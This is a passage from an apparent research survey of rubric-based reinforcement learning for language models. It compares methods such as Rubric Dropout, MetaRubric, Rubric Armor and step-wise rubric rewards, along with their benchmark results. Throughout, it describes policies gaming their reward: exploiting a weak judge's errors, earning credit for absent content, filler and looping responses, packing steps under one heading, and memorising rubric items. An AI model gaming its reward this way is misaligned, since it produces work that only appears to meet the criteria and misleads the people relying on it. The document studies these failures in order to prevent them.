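Here x is the question, C is the rubric, and o is a response written with the rubric visible. Suppose the average log-probability per token of o is −0.70 with the rubric and −0.90 without it, a gap of −0.20. If training raises the value without the rubric to −0.80 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap becomes −0.10. A gap closer to zero means that the policy depends less on the rubric to write this kind of response.

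This could be a sign of memorisation, but it coincided with higher scores from the panel. Within each of the four training runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. High correlations are common when two measures both rise and then level off, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest reward. With the weak judge, both measures stopped improving partway through training, while the judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end.

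A likely explanation is that a policy shown the rubric usually tries to meet its criteria, while a policy exploiting the judge produces text that only appears to meet them, so its responses don't become more like those written with the rubric visible. Response length doesn't explain the pattern, because responses lengthened most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

Learning what a rubric is likely to contain is therefore not a fault in itself, just as a doctor who knows what a good answer should include doesn't need a checklist each time. On the medical test questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Much of that gap comes from facts stated in the rubric, so a policy can't be expected to close it completely. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to at most 0.38, which closes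 about a quarter of the gap.

The gap can help show when a policy has stopped learning the rubric's criteria and started learning the judge's errors. But the panel's reward is still a rubric score, so the gap can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

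### Does the improvement carry over to other tasks?

A test with its own answer key can be scored without the training judge or its rubrics. Bhattarai and colleagues used four such tests after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions drawn from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. During training, the policy saw only the question, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also saw the source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The judge could therefore check a response against facts the policy had to recall from memory.

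On new questions from the same collection, the policy earned 71.7% of the available rubric credit, compared with 26.1% for the untrained model and 41.8% for a model trained to imitate answers. GPT-OSS-20B graded the answers in both training and testing, and its instructions listed expected keywords for each criterion. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning to use technical terms that raise the grade, so the outside tests are more convincing.

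| Test | Untrained | Trained with rubrics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 84.53% | 85.44% | +0.91 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06% | 52.88% | +2.82 |
| GPQA Main (graduate-level science) | 25.22% | 33.93% | +8.71 |
| GPQA Diamond (a harder subset) | 24.24% | 32.32% | +8.08 |

The policy improved on all four tests, and the judge's errors could not have directly produced those gains. The gains were largest in science, the subject of the training questions, so Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that the policy learned general habits such as using precise terms and justifying its claims.

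The science results are harder to interpret than they look in the table. GPQA questions have four options, and the untrained model scored no better than the 25% expected from random guessing. It may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had trouble with the answer format, which training could fix without making it better at science. The gain on GPQA Diamond is 16 of 198 questions in a single training run.

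The four outside tests also compared the rubric-trained policy only with the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning produced large gains even from spurious rewards, so a gain over the untrained model doesn't prove that the rubrics caused it. Comparing the policy with one trained on the same questions using a random reward, or a single overall mark from the same judge, would show how much the rubrics added. The imitation-trained model would also have been a useful comparison because it learned from the same documents, but Bhattarai and colleagues tested it only on their own rubric questions.

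## How can a rubric be made harder to memorise?

A fixed rubric applies the same criteria every time its prompt comes up, and general criteria such as "well organised" recur across many prompts. Once a policy finds a shortcut that satisfies one of them, training keeps reinforcing that shortcut. Researchers have tried hiding part of the rubric at each step, rewriting it as the policy changes, and searching it for loopholes before training starts.

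Hiding part of the rubric is the simplest of these methods. In *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues leave a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each training step. To find out whether this helps, they first needed a way to tell real improvement from exploitation.

### Two judges and one policy

The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the model being trained answered a separate set of test questions. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, both graded the answers against the same criteria. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations. The science test was 368 questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions.

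When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on medicine without dropout, the scores from the training judge and the stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

A gap between the two judges' scores proves little by itself, because one judge may be more lenient. But fixed leniency can't make the scores move in opposite directions. If GPT-4o-mini always added 30 points, its score would fall whenever the stronger judge's score fell. Its score would also fall with the stronger judge's if it credited every criterion that was met and half of those that weren't. If the share of criteria met dropped from 30% to 20%, its score would drop from 65% to 60%.

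A bias that changes during training could still produce the pattern, for example if the stronger judge becomes harsher as responses get longer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves can't rule this out, so they also examined the responses. Late in the science run without dropout, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit. This makes it more likely that the stronger judge was right to lower its scores.

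### Hiding criteria at random

For each prompt and training step, the program picks a random fraction f of the criteria to drop, always keeping at least three. The reward is the weighted fraction of the remaining criteria that the response meets:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, s_k is 1 if the response meets it, and m_k is 1 if the criterion stays in. The m values form a mask. The judge still grades the whole rubric in a single call, so the method needs no extra judging. All evaluations use the full rubric.

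All the traces in a GRPO group share the same mask, because GRPO compares them with each other. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria. Trace C meets four of them, and trace D meets only two of those four. With separate masks, the program might grade C on three criteria that include both of its failures, and D on three that include both of its successes. C would then score 1/3 and D 2/3. With a shared mask, D can never score higher than C, because C meets every criterion that D meets.

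Dropout makes some advantages noisier than others. Let d_k be a trace's result on criterion k minus the group's average result on it. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and if the program drops each criterion independently, the trace's advantage has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k d_k \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

Suppose two traces are each 1 point ahead of their group on the full rubric. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second is 0.1 ahead on each of ten criteria. With 50% dropout, both have an average advantage of 0.5, but the first trace's advantage is always either 0 or 1, while the second's is usually between 0.3 and 0.7. The model should therefore be slower to learn a trick that satisfies one criterion than to learn a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

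The formula also shows the method's main limit, which is that a trick that satisfies one criterion earns the same average advantage, relative to everything else, as it would without dropout. If a thousand prompts share the criterion "well organised", about half of them still include it at any given step, so much of the noise from dropout averages out across prompts. Dropout also doesn't protect against a policy that has memorised every item. If the policy always writes 36, 50 and 25 for the running example, it meets whichever criteria remain.

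### Criteria that say the same thing

Many rubrics contain criteria that nearly repeat each other. One training rubric, for a question about rolling a die, has three criteria for the same calculation: using the probability formula, computing the fraction, and giving the answer as 1/2. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability 0.5, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Otherwise, at least one remains and still rewards the same behaviour.

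Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the three copies disappear together 50% of the time. The grouping happens once, before training, and relies on the text alone, so it can miss two criteria that overlap in practice but use different words.

With about half the rubric dropped, Block Dropout beat independent dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points on the stronger judge's score. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the only combination the team ran twice.

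### How much does dropout help?

The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, after exploitation had set in.

| Subject | Model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine | 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science | 8B | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
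| Science | 4B | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

For the smallest medical model, dropping 30% of the criteria added 1.7 points, but dropping half made no difference. In a wider test on the 8-billion-parameter medical model, dropping rates from 20% to 50% all helped at least slightly, while 60% hurt performance. Yang and colleagues think that at 60% the remaining criteria no longer cover everything that matters.

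The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice in medicine with half of the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. The variation between these runs also affects the Block Dropout comparison. They compared the later run of each kind and found a lead of 2.8 points, but averaging both runs reduces it to about 0.9.

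The science gains for the largest model are more convincing because both dropout rates added more than six points. At step 600, the training judge credited about the same share of criteria with and without dropout (88.3% and 89.5%), but the stronger judge confirmed 53.4% with dropout and 46.0% without it. The improvement was largest on criteria that require analysis, such as comparing methods or explaining limitations.

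Even there, dropout only slowed the exploitation. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, at 67.5% and 69.8%. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would therefore have produced a much better science model than continuing to step 600 with dropout. But finding the peak requires regular grading by a stronger judge, so dropout is most useful when developers can't do this or need to train for longer.

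The 600 steps covered the training prompts only about 1.3 times, so the policy mostly practised on prompts it had seen at most once before. The experiment therefore mainly concerns criteria that recur across prompts and the judge's errors. It gives little evidence on whether dropout prevents a policy from recalling one prompt's rubric.

### Changing the criteria during training

Dropout adds no criteria to the rubric, so it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, add criteria during training. Before each update, a language model compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It turns the differences into new criteria, about eight per prompt after duplicates are removed, and adds them to a human-written rubric. For example, if the policy has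 started to praise its own answers, a new criterion can reward responses that don't.

Rezaei and colleagues support this with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can push training in the wrong direction. If g is the average policy update under the complete rubric and ĝ is the update under the rubric in use, then

$$\|g - \hat{g}\| \le S \sum_{\text{missing } j} |w_j|$$

where S measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. This assumes that the new criterion belongs in the complete rubric and has the right weight, which a language model can get wrong.

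The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare the trained model's answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model. The win rate was 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone and 55.0% with the added criteria. The length-adjusted win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the gain may come from longer answers. The score on GPQA-Diamond improved by 1.9 points, or about four questions. The method needs an extra set of responses and eight comparisons for every prompt at every step.

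*DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics to train models that research a question and write up what they find. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested a method modelled on it with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Across five measures of instruction-following, the policy averaged 51.0 when trained with changing rubrics and 50.5 with fixed ones.

Kim and colleagues' own method did slightly better, at 52.0, by changing the prompts too. When two responses to a prompt are equally good, a larger model adds a new requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. The purpose was to make harder prompts that would separate good responses from bad ones, but a response memorised for the old prompt would also no longer earn full credit. The differences are small, though, and the study repeated only the evaluation, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between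 training runs.

#### Testing each criterion against expert answers

A changing rubric can drift away from what matters. Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, try to prevent this with a few expert answers, eight in their experiments. The value of a criterion is how much better the expert answer satisfies it than the model's answers do:

$$\text{value}(r) = v(\text{expert answer}, r) - \text{average of } v(\text{model answers}, r)$$

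One method stores valuable criteria in a memory that guides a rubric-writing model. The team then trains a policy to satisfy the resulting rubrics and uses the policy's answers as harder comparisons to find what the rubrics miss.

One question was about a stroke patient who arrived five hours after the first symptoms. Before the harder answers were introduced, some of the highest-valued criteria in memory concerned presentation, such as "Avoids markdown formatting and presents the answer in a single paragraph". Afterwards, the memory gained a criterion for explaining why the recommended treatment suited the patient better than the alternatives. The new criterion is clearly more useful, but the old ones show a weakness of the method, because a criterion can separate expert answers from model answers by style alone.

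In medicine, a policy trained with these rubrics beat the untrained model in 60.6% of comparisons. The figure was 56.0% without the harder answers and 49.6% with the dataset's original rubrics. For summaries of government reports, the method reached 52.9%, against 48.9% for rubrics written from a few examples, and the harder answers added only 0.3 points. The judge saw the expert answer in each comparison, so it may have favoured policies that had learned the experts' style. Each round of harder answers requires another round of reinforcement learning.

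#### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) starts from an experiment showing that a judge may rely little on the content a criterion requires. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that satisfied a particular criterion from 1,000 responses that had earned credit for it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Fan and Yoon call credit for absent content "Vacuous Credit".

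Their remedy has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The method uses the lowest score. After each stage of training, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. It also rewrites unclear criteria, but keeps only the changes that improve agreement with a panel of reference judges.

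The method also pairs each training prompt with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age, and has its own rubric. A policy that had memorised 36 for the running example would lose credit for repeating it on a copy where the question is 15% of 260. Of the methods in this section, this is the most direct defence against recalling rubric items, although a policy could still memorise both versions.

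On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with known answers, *MetaRubric* beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points, depending on the model. But it beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points, so most of the gain didn't require changing the rubric. On HealthBench-Hard, one of those algorithms did slightly better than *MetaRubric* with the 4-billion-parameter model (13.3% against 13.0%). Each result comes from a single training run.

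Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy using only the final version of the rubric. This recovered 5.0% of the full method's gain on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7% on a dental X-ray test. On HealthBench-Hard, the new policy scored 9.0%, below the 10.6% from ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that the order of the rubric changes matters because each version targets the policy's errors at the time. So a rubric adapted to one policy's late errors may be a poor starting point for another.

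### Improving the rubric before training

Revising a rubric during training adds work at every stage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, which they presented at ICLR in 2026, improve it in advance by concentrating on the best answers. They argue that errors in ranking excellent and good answers do the most damage, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers much more common. In theory, the best policy π for a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original policy π₀, is

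$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, training raises the probability of an answer scoring 1.0, relative to one scoring 0.5, by a factor of about 148 (e⁵). If the wrong answer gets the top score, training makes it very common. Ranking two bad answers in the wrong order has little effect.

The method collects answers from several strong models and scores them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the top two and adds a criterion that separates them. The process repeats with the new top two. In one case, two good answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

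Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. In medicine, the model trained with the refined rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons, against 21.7% for the one trained with the initial rubrics. With the refined rubrics, the decline from exploitation started later but still happened. Their scores matched GPT-4.1's preferences on only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as failures. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. The team chose this to isolate the effect of the refinement, but the win rates therefore can't show whether GPT-4.1's preferences were right. Refining the rubrics also requires a set of answers from stronger models and several comparisons for each prompt.

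Good answers may not reveal how a policy could cheat. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore attacks each rubric before training. A language model tries to write an answer that passes every criterion but fails the task. If a judge gives the answer full marks and another model confirms a serious fault, a third model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the faulty answer then loses credit and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The attacks stop after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row bring no change.

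In the running example, trace B would be a successful attack on a rubric that only required each step to be shown. But repairing that rubric by requiring 36 would give the policy a specific number to memorise. Attacking a rubric can therefore help fix missing or vague criteria without making its items harder to memorise.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals and 74.0% for rubrics refined by the method in *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an actual faulty answer. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

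Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, and they kept their lead after adjustments for length or style. On HealthBench-Hard, they beat policies trained with the method in *Chasing the Tail* by 1.1 to 2.2 points. The paper fairly calls this indirect evidence against reward hacking, since nobody tracked a second judge's score during training. Repairing a rubric takes many model calls but only has to be done once.

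### What would a fair test of memorisation need?

A good test score should rule out all four kinds of rubric memorisation described in the previous section, which requires four conditions:

- **Unseen prompts**, so that the policy can't recall their rubrics.
- **Criteria from outside the training rubrics**, so that a standard format learned from those rubrics earns less.
- **A different judge**, preferably from another developer, so that the training judge's errors don't earn credit.
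- **An overall judgement without the rubric**, so that faults outside the listed criteria count.

| Study | Unseen prompts | New criteria | Different judge | Judgement without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Yes | Yes, written to the same guidelines | Yes | Yes |
| *SibylSense* | Yes | Final test used no rubric | Yes, same developer | Yes, with an expert answer |
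| *MetaRubric* | Yes | Yes, from the same benchmark | Yes | Only through PubMedQA's answer key |
| *Rubric Armor* | Yes | Yes | Larger version of the training judge | Yes |
| *Chasing the Tail* | Yes | Yes | Larger version of the training judge | Yes, by the model that wrote the rubrics |

The condition missing from *Rubric Dropout* could change its conclusion. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose study also met all four conditions, found that judges usually preferred the trained medical policy when they had the rubric, but the untrained model when they didn't. Dropout might raise the rubric score given by the stronger judge while the answers still get worse in ways no criterion covers.

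Rezaei and colleagues met all four conditions but used them to compare finished models, and didn't track the judges' scores separately to see when, or whether, exploitation began. Combining their tests with the two-judge method would show whether new criteria prevent the decline or only raise the peak.

Even a study that met every condition couldn't measure how much a policy recalls, because unseen prompts give it no opportunity to recall anything. Measuring recall requires altered copies of the training prompts. *MetaRubric* generates such copies, but it trains on them, so they can't serve as the test.

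## Can rubric criteria be attached to single steps?

Most of the rubric rewards described so far end up as one number per trace, so trace C's halving mistake gets the same credit as its correct 36 and 50. But many criteria concern a single step. In the running example, "reaches 36" applies only to the first line. Xie and colleagues, who counted how often an answer-only reward misjudges steps, built a method on this idea called Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR). They released the paper in May 2026 and revised it in November.

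### From criteria to step rewards

Each training problem has its own rubric with three types of items. *Suggest* items describe steps that a standard solution needs, *pitfall* items describe known mistakes, and *bonus* items describe something optional, such as a much shorter derivation. The policy has to write its solution under numbered step headings. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, then identifies whether each item applies to the solution and which step it concerns.

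Each item that applies earns or costs a fixed amount:

$$\delta_j = \begin{cases} +R_{\text{suggest}}/N_{\text{suggest}} & \text{if the trace takes the suggested step} \\ -R_{\text{pitfall}}/N_{\text{pitfall}} & \text{if the trace makes the mistake} \\ +R_{\text{bonus}}/N_{\text{bonus}} & \text{if the trace earns the bonus} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

R is the total budget for a type and N is the number of items of that type, so a longer rubric isn't worth more. The program adds up the amounts at step k of trace i to get a step score, d. It then compares that score with the scores at step k in the other traces and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

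$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} + \frac{d_{k,i} - \text{mean}(d_k)}{\text{std}(d_k)}$$

The first term is the outcome advantage, which depends on the answer and a small reward for correct formatting. The second term is the step's offset. If every trace does equally well at step k, the offset there is zero.

Suppose the rubric for the running example has one suggest item per step: reaches 36, reaches 50 by valid arithmetic, and halves 50 to get 25. At each step, two traces meet the item and two don't, so the offsets are +1 and −1.

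| Trace | Outcome advantage | Step offsets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1, +1, +1 | +2, +2, +2 |
| B | +1 | −1, −1, +1 | 0, 0, +2 |
| C | −1 | +1, +1, −1 | 0, 0, −2 |
| D | −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −2, −2, −2 |

B's 34 and its false addition lose their reward, and C's 36 and 50 lose their penalty. Both wrong cells in the first section's table are now neutral, but neither has changed sign. D's addition and halving now get −2 instead of −1, even though they are correct given its 24, because the rubric items can only be met by particular results.

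When every attempt fails, only the offsets remain. In a group of C and three copies of D, C's steps that reach 36 and 50 would each get +1.73, and D's first two steps would each get −0.58. No trace halves 50 correctly, so the last step gets zero in every trace, including C's, where it is a mistake.

The table assumes the judge ties each unmet item to a step. The judge's instructions also allow it to answer that no step is relevant, which would be a reasonable answer for B's missing 36. If the program then leaves the item out, only A and C have an item at step 1. They tie, their offset is zero, and B's 34 keeps its full +1. If the judge treated every unmet item this way, all the offsets in the example would disappear. SRaR can therefore penalise a missing step only if the judge identifies where it should have been.

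In a check on 664 items from training, the judge and two of the paper's authors agreed 89.3% of the time on whether an item applied. When both named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. The judge named the same step in 99.7% of repeated readings, so repeating the judgement wouldn't correct most of these disagreements.

### Rubrics from right and wrong solutions

Xie and colleagues needed rubrics for thousands of problems, so they had GPT-5 write them. GPT-5 wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program sorted these by whether the final answer was right. GPT-5 then received both groups, with labels and the correct answer, and wrote a short list of criteria that distinguished them. The team calls this contrastive rubric distillation. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, lists several other methods that derive criteria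 by contrasting preferred and rejected responses. Xie and colleagues don't need anyone to state a preference, because their method uses the known answer to determine which solutions count as good.

In one problem, x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and the task is to find xy + 1/(xy). The suggest items are to multiply the equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtract the 2 to get 10. The pitfall is forgetting the 2. The bonus is for finding the answer without solving for x or y.

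The finished dataset has 16,560 problems with an average of 7.5 items each, including one that checks the final answer. About 4.6 are suggest items, 1.3 are pitfalls and 0.7 are bonuses. Gemini 3 Flash judged 98% of a large sample of items to be valid, and two of the authors agreed with its verdicts on 92 of 100.

Sorting by final answer has the usual weakness that it would put an unsound success such as trace B among the good solutions, though seeing several solutions at once should help GPT-5 notice the flawed one. A larger worry is that the pitfalls describe GPT-5's mistakes, and an 8-billion-parameter model probably goes wrong in other ways and much earlier. Xie and colleagues argue that items based on observed failures will target errors the policy is likely to make, but the failures they observed were GPT-5's. They acknowledge that rubrics from a single model may inherit its habits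 and blind spots.

### How much does step credit add?

The team trained two Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The fairest comparison is with Gunjal and colleagues' single-score reward, because it used the same rubrics, judge and training data. DAPO in this table is a refined version of GRPO that learns from answers alone.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
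|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| GRPO, answers only | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| DAPO, answers only | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| Rubric, one score per trace | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Rubric, step by step (SRaR) | 72.53 | 75.81 |

Step credit added 3.57 points for the smaller model and 2.75 for the larger one. The single-score rubric had added only 1.7 and 0.75 points to DAPO, so most of the rubrics' benefit came from crediting individual steps. The tests are graded against answer keys, so these gains can't come from learning to write what the judge scores highly.

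The advantage also held when the rubric contained only one type of item. SRaR led the single-score version by 2.86 points with suggest items, 4.28 with pitfalls and 2.89 with bonuses. The content of the rubric seems to matter surprisingly little here. SRaR scored 70.89 with bonus items alone, fewer than one per problem, and adding all the other items raised this by only 1.6 points.

Replacing the judge made a difference of similar size. The average fell to 70.86 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and to 71.00 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both are above the single-score result, but the drop is close to half of SRaR's lead over it. The smaller judge did slightly better than the larger one, so some of the drop may be ordinary variation between training runs.

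Xie and colleagues suggest that step credit helps most on problems with long solutions. Across the six benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model's gain correlated strongly with the average number of steps (r = 0.91). On one set of olympiad problems, the lead grew from 0.7 points on the easiest fifth to 13.4 on the hardest. But the larger model's results don't fit this explanation. On Minerva, the benchmark with the shortest solutions, the smaller model gained nothing and the larger model gained 6.62 points. On both AIME tests, where solutions are longest, the larger model gained less than a point.

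Results were weaker in programming. SRaR beat the single-score rubric on all four code benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Compared with DAPO, which learned only from unit tests, it scored 1.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench, about the same on two others and slightly lower on the fourth.

### Is the reasoning itself better?

The paper's main measure of reasoning is the share of AIME 2025 attempts with a right answer and no wrong step. It rose from 34.5% (10 of 29 traces) under the single-score rubric to 46.7% (14 of 30) under SRaR. With only one attempt at each of 30 problems, a gap of four traces could easily be chance.

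Xie and colleagues also stress that all 14 of SRaR's right answers rested on correct steps. Their table shows the same for the untrained model's four right answers, although they describe SRaR as the only model with no unsound successes. Two of the single-score model's 12 right answers rested on unsound steps. Three of SRaR's failed traces passed every step check, so the step verdicts are rough estimates, like those in the 1,000-solution sample.

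The evidence on looping comes from far more data, with 32 attempts at each problem. A response counted as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, started again at step 1, repeated a step heading, or had more than 10% duplicate paragraphs.

| Model | Responses that loop | Self-correction phrases per response | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% | 16.1% |
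| Single-score rubric | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| SRaR | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% | 52.8% |

By the paper's own measure, the untrained model looped most, and training with the single-score rubric reduced looping slightly. The paper nevertheless presents looping as a way of gaming that rubric, which rewards visible effort such as rechecking. Training did change the kind of loop. The untrained model hardly ever corrected itself, so its loops must have been mainly repeated headings or paragraphs, while the rubric-trained model wrote "wait" and restarted its calculation. One such response to a geometry problem ran to 30,922 characters, with 34 revisions and no answer. SRaR solved the same problem in four steps and 6,640 characters.

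This looks like a habit the rubric encouraged, but the table has no row for DAPO. Training on answers alone can also teach a model to recheck its work, so a DAPO row would show how much of the increase came from the rubric.

SRaR's advantage on AIME 2025 seems to come from looping responses, which it produced less often and finished more successfully. When responses didn't loop, the two trained models were about equally accurate (last column). This comparison isn't exact, because the single-score model may have looped on the harder problems, leaving easier ones in the last column. Still, a good part of the benefit may be that SRaR's policy reaches an answer before its 8,192 tokens run out.

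### Comparing step 3 with step 3

SRaR compares steps by number, but steps with the same number can contain different work. Suppose trace C opened by restating the question. Its 36 would become step 2, its 50 step 3, and its halving mistake step 4. No other trace has a step 4, so the mistake would have no offset and its total would improve from −2 to −1. The correct 50 would be compared with the other traces' halving and get −0.42 instead of 0. SRaR's real solutions often open with a step called "Understand the problem".

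The opposite trick is to put everything under one heading, which Xie and colleagues saw when they replaced the comparison across traces with raw step scores. Every token in a step then gets the sum of that step's items, so putting all three calculations in one step gives each token three times the reward it would get if they were in separate steps. The policy began writing thousands of tokens under "Step 1" and never started a step 2. Its average fell to 56.76, about three points above the untrained model's.

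Normalisation prevented this collapse, but it doesn't remove the incentive to pack several operations into one step. The paper argues that packing would only make the credit coarser, without raising it. This is true if every trace packs its steps in the same way. Suppose a second copy of A, written under a single heading, replaces trace B in the group. The scores at step 1 are 1 for A, 3 for the packed copy, 1 for C and 0 for D. The packed copy gets an offset of +1.61 on every token, while the equally correct 36 in A's first step gets −0.23. A's later steps do better, but its average offset is still only +0.63. The trained policy did keep using several steps, so other pressures must have been stronger during the 200 training steps. But solutions averaged only 3.6 steps on AIME 2025, which suggests that one "step" often held many inferences.

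Comparing steps by position avoids one bias. *A²TGPO* (2026), which trains agents that act over several turns, shows that pooling all positions favours some of them regardless of how well the agent acted there. With a separate average for each position, an action that is average for its position always scores zero. But *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for search agents, argues that a search made before the agent has found any evidence isn't comparable to one made after it has established several facts. It compares steps taken with the same knowledge, and uses broader groups when there are too few such steps. *GraphPO* (2026) similarly compares only steps that start from the same point in the reasoning, even if the traces reached that point in different words.

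#### Medical steps in similar contexts

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of grouping with a rubric. Its policy answers medical questions by searching for evidence, and each step ends in a search or an answer. All questions share one five-part rubric, based on how clinicians practise evidence-based medicine: ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the conclusion.

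The team began with 26 criteria and tested them on 300 traces from a stronger model. A program merged criteria whose verdicts were highly correlated, removed those that nearly every trace met or failed, and rewrote those that seldom applied. Three rounds of this left 15 criteria, which a medical expert then edited.

A fixed rule assigns the criteria to steps, so no judge has to. The "ask" criteria apply to the first step, "acquire" to searches, "appraise" and "apply" to any step that follows retrieved evidence, and "assess" to the final answer. The program then compares each step's score with the scores of steps whose context text is at least 80% similar. It adds 0.05 times the result to the outcome advantage, whereas SRaR gives its offset a weight of 1.

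The next table applies the same grouping to the running example, but keeps SRaR's items and weight and requires contexts to match exactly.

| Trace | Compared by position | Compared by context |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +2, +2 | +2, +1, +2 |
| B | 0, 0, +2 | 0, +1, +1 |
| C | 0, 0, −2 | 0, −1, −2 |
| D | −2, −2, −2 | −2, −1, −1 |

Context grouping is fairer to D, whose correct arithmetic no longer gets an extra penalty. But B's false addition keeps its reward, because no other trace starts from 34 and there is nothing to compare it with. C's correct 50 keeps its penalty, because the only comparable step is A's and the two tie. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general weakness, since a step gets no signal if its context is unique or its peers all did equally well. Looser matching finds more peers, but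 it could also match "15% of 240 is 34" with "15% of 240 is 36", which are nearly identical as text.

In *FaithMed*'s experiments, the step scores clearly helped. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks, with and without a first stage of imitating a stronger model.

| Reward | 1.7B | 4B | 1.7B after imitation | 4B after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
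| Answers and one process score per trace | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Answers and step scores | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

Giving each trace a single process score added almost nothing and sometimes hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a score rewards or penalises an early search for how well the policy later appraised the evidence. They also tried grouping steps by context while still giving each step the whole trace's score, which helped only a little. The method needed both a separate score for each step and a comparison with other steps in a similar context.

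The gains are uneven. More than half of the 4-billion-parameter model's lead over answer-only training comes from MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, where its score rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Imitation alone reached 57.8% on that test. After imitation, the average benefit of step scores shrinks to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger.

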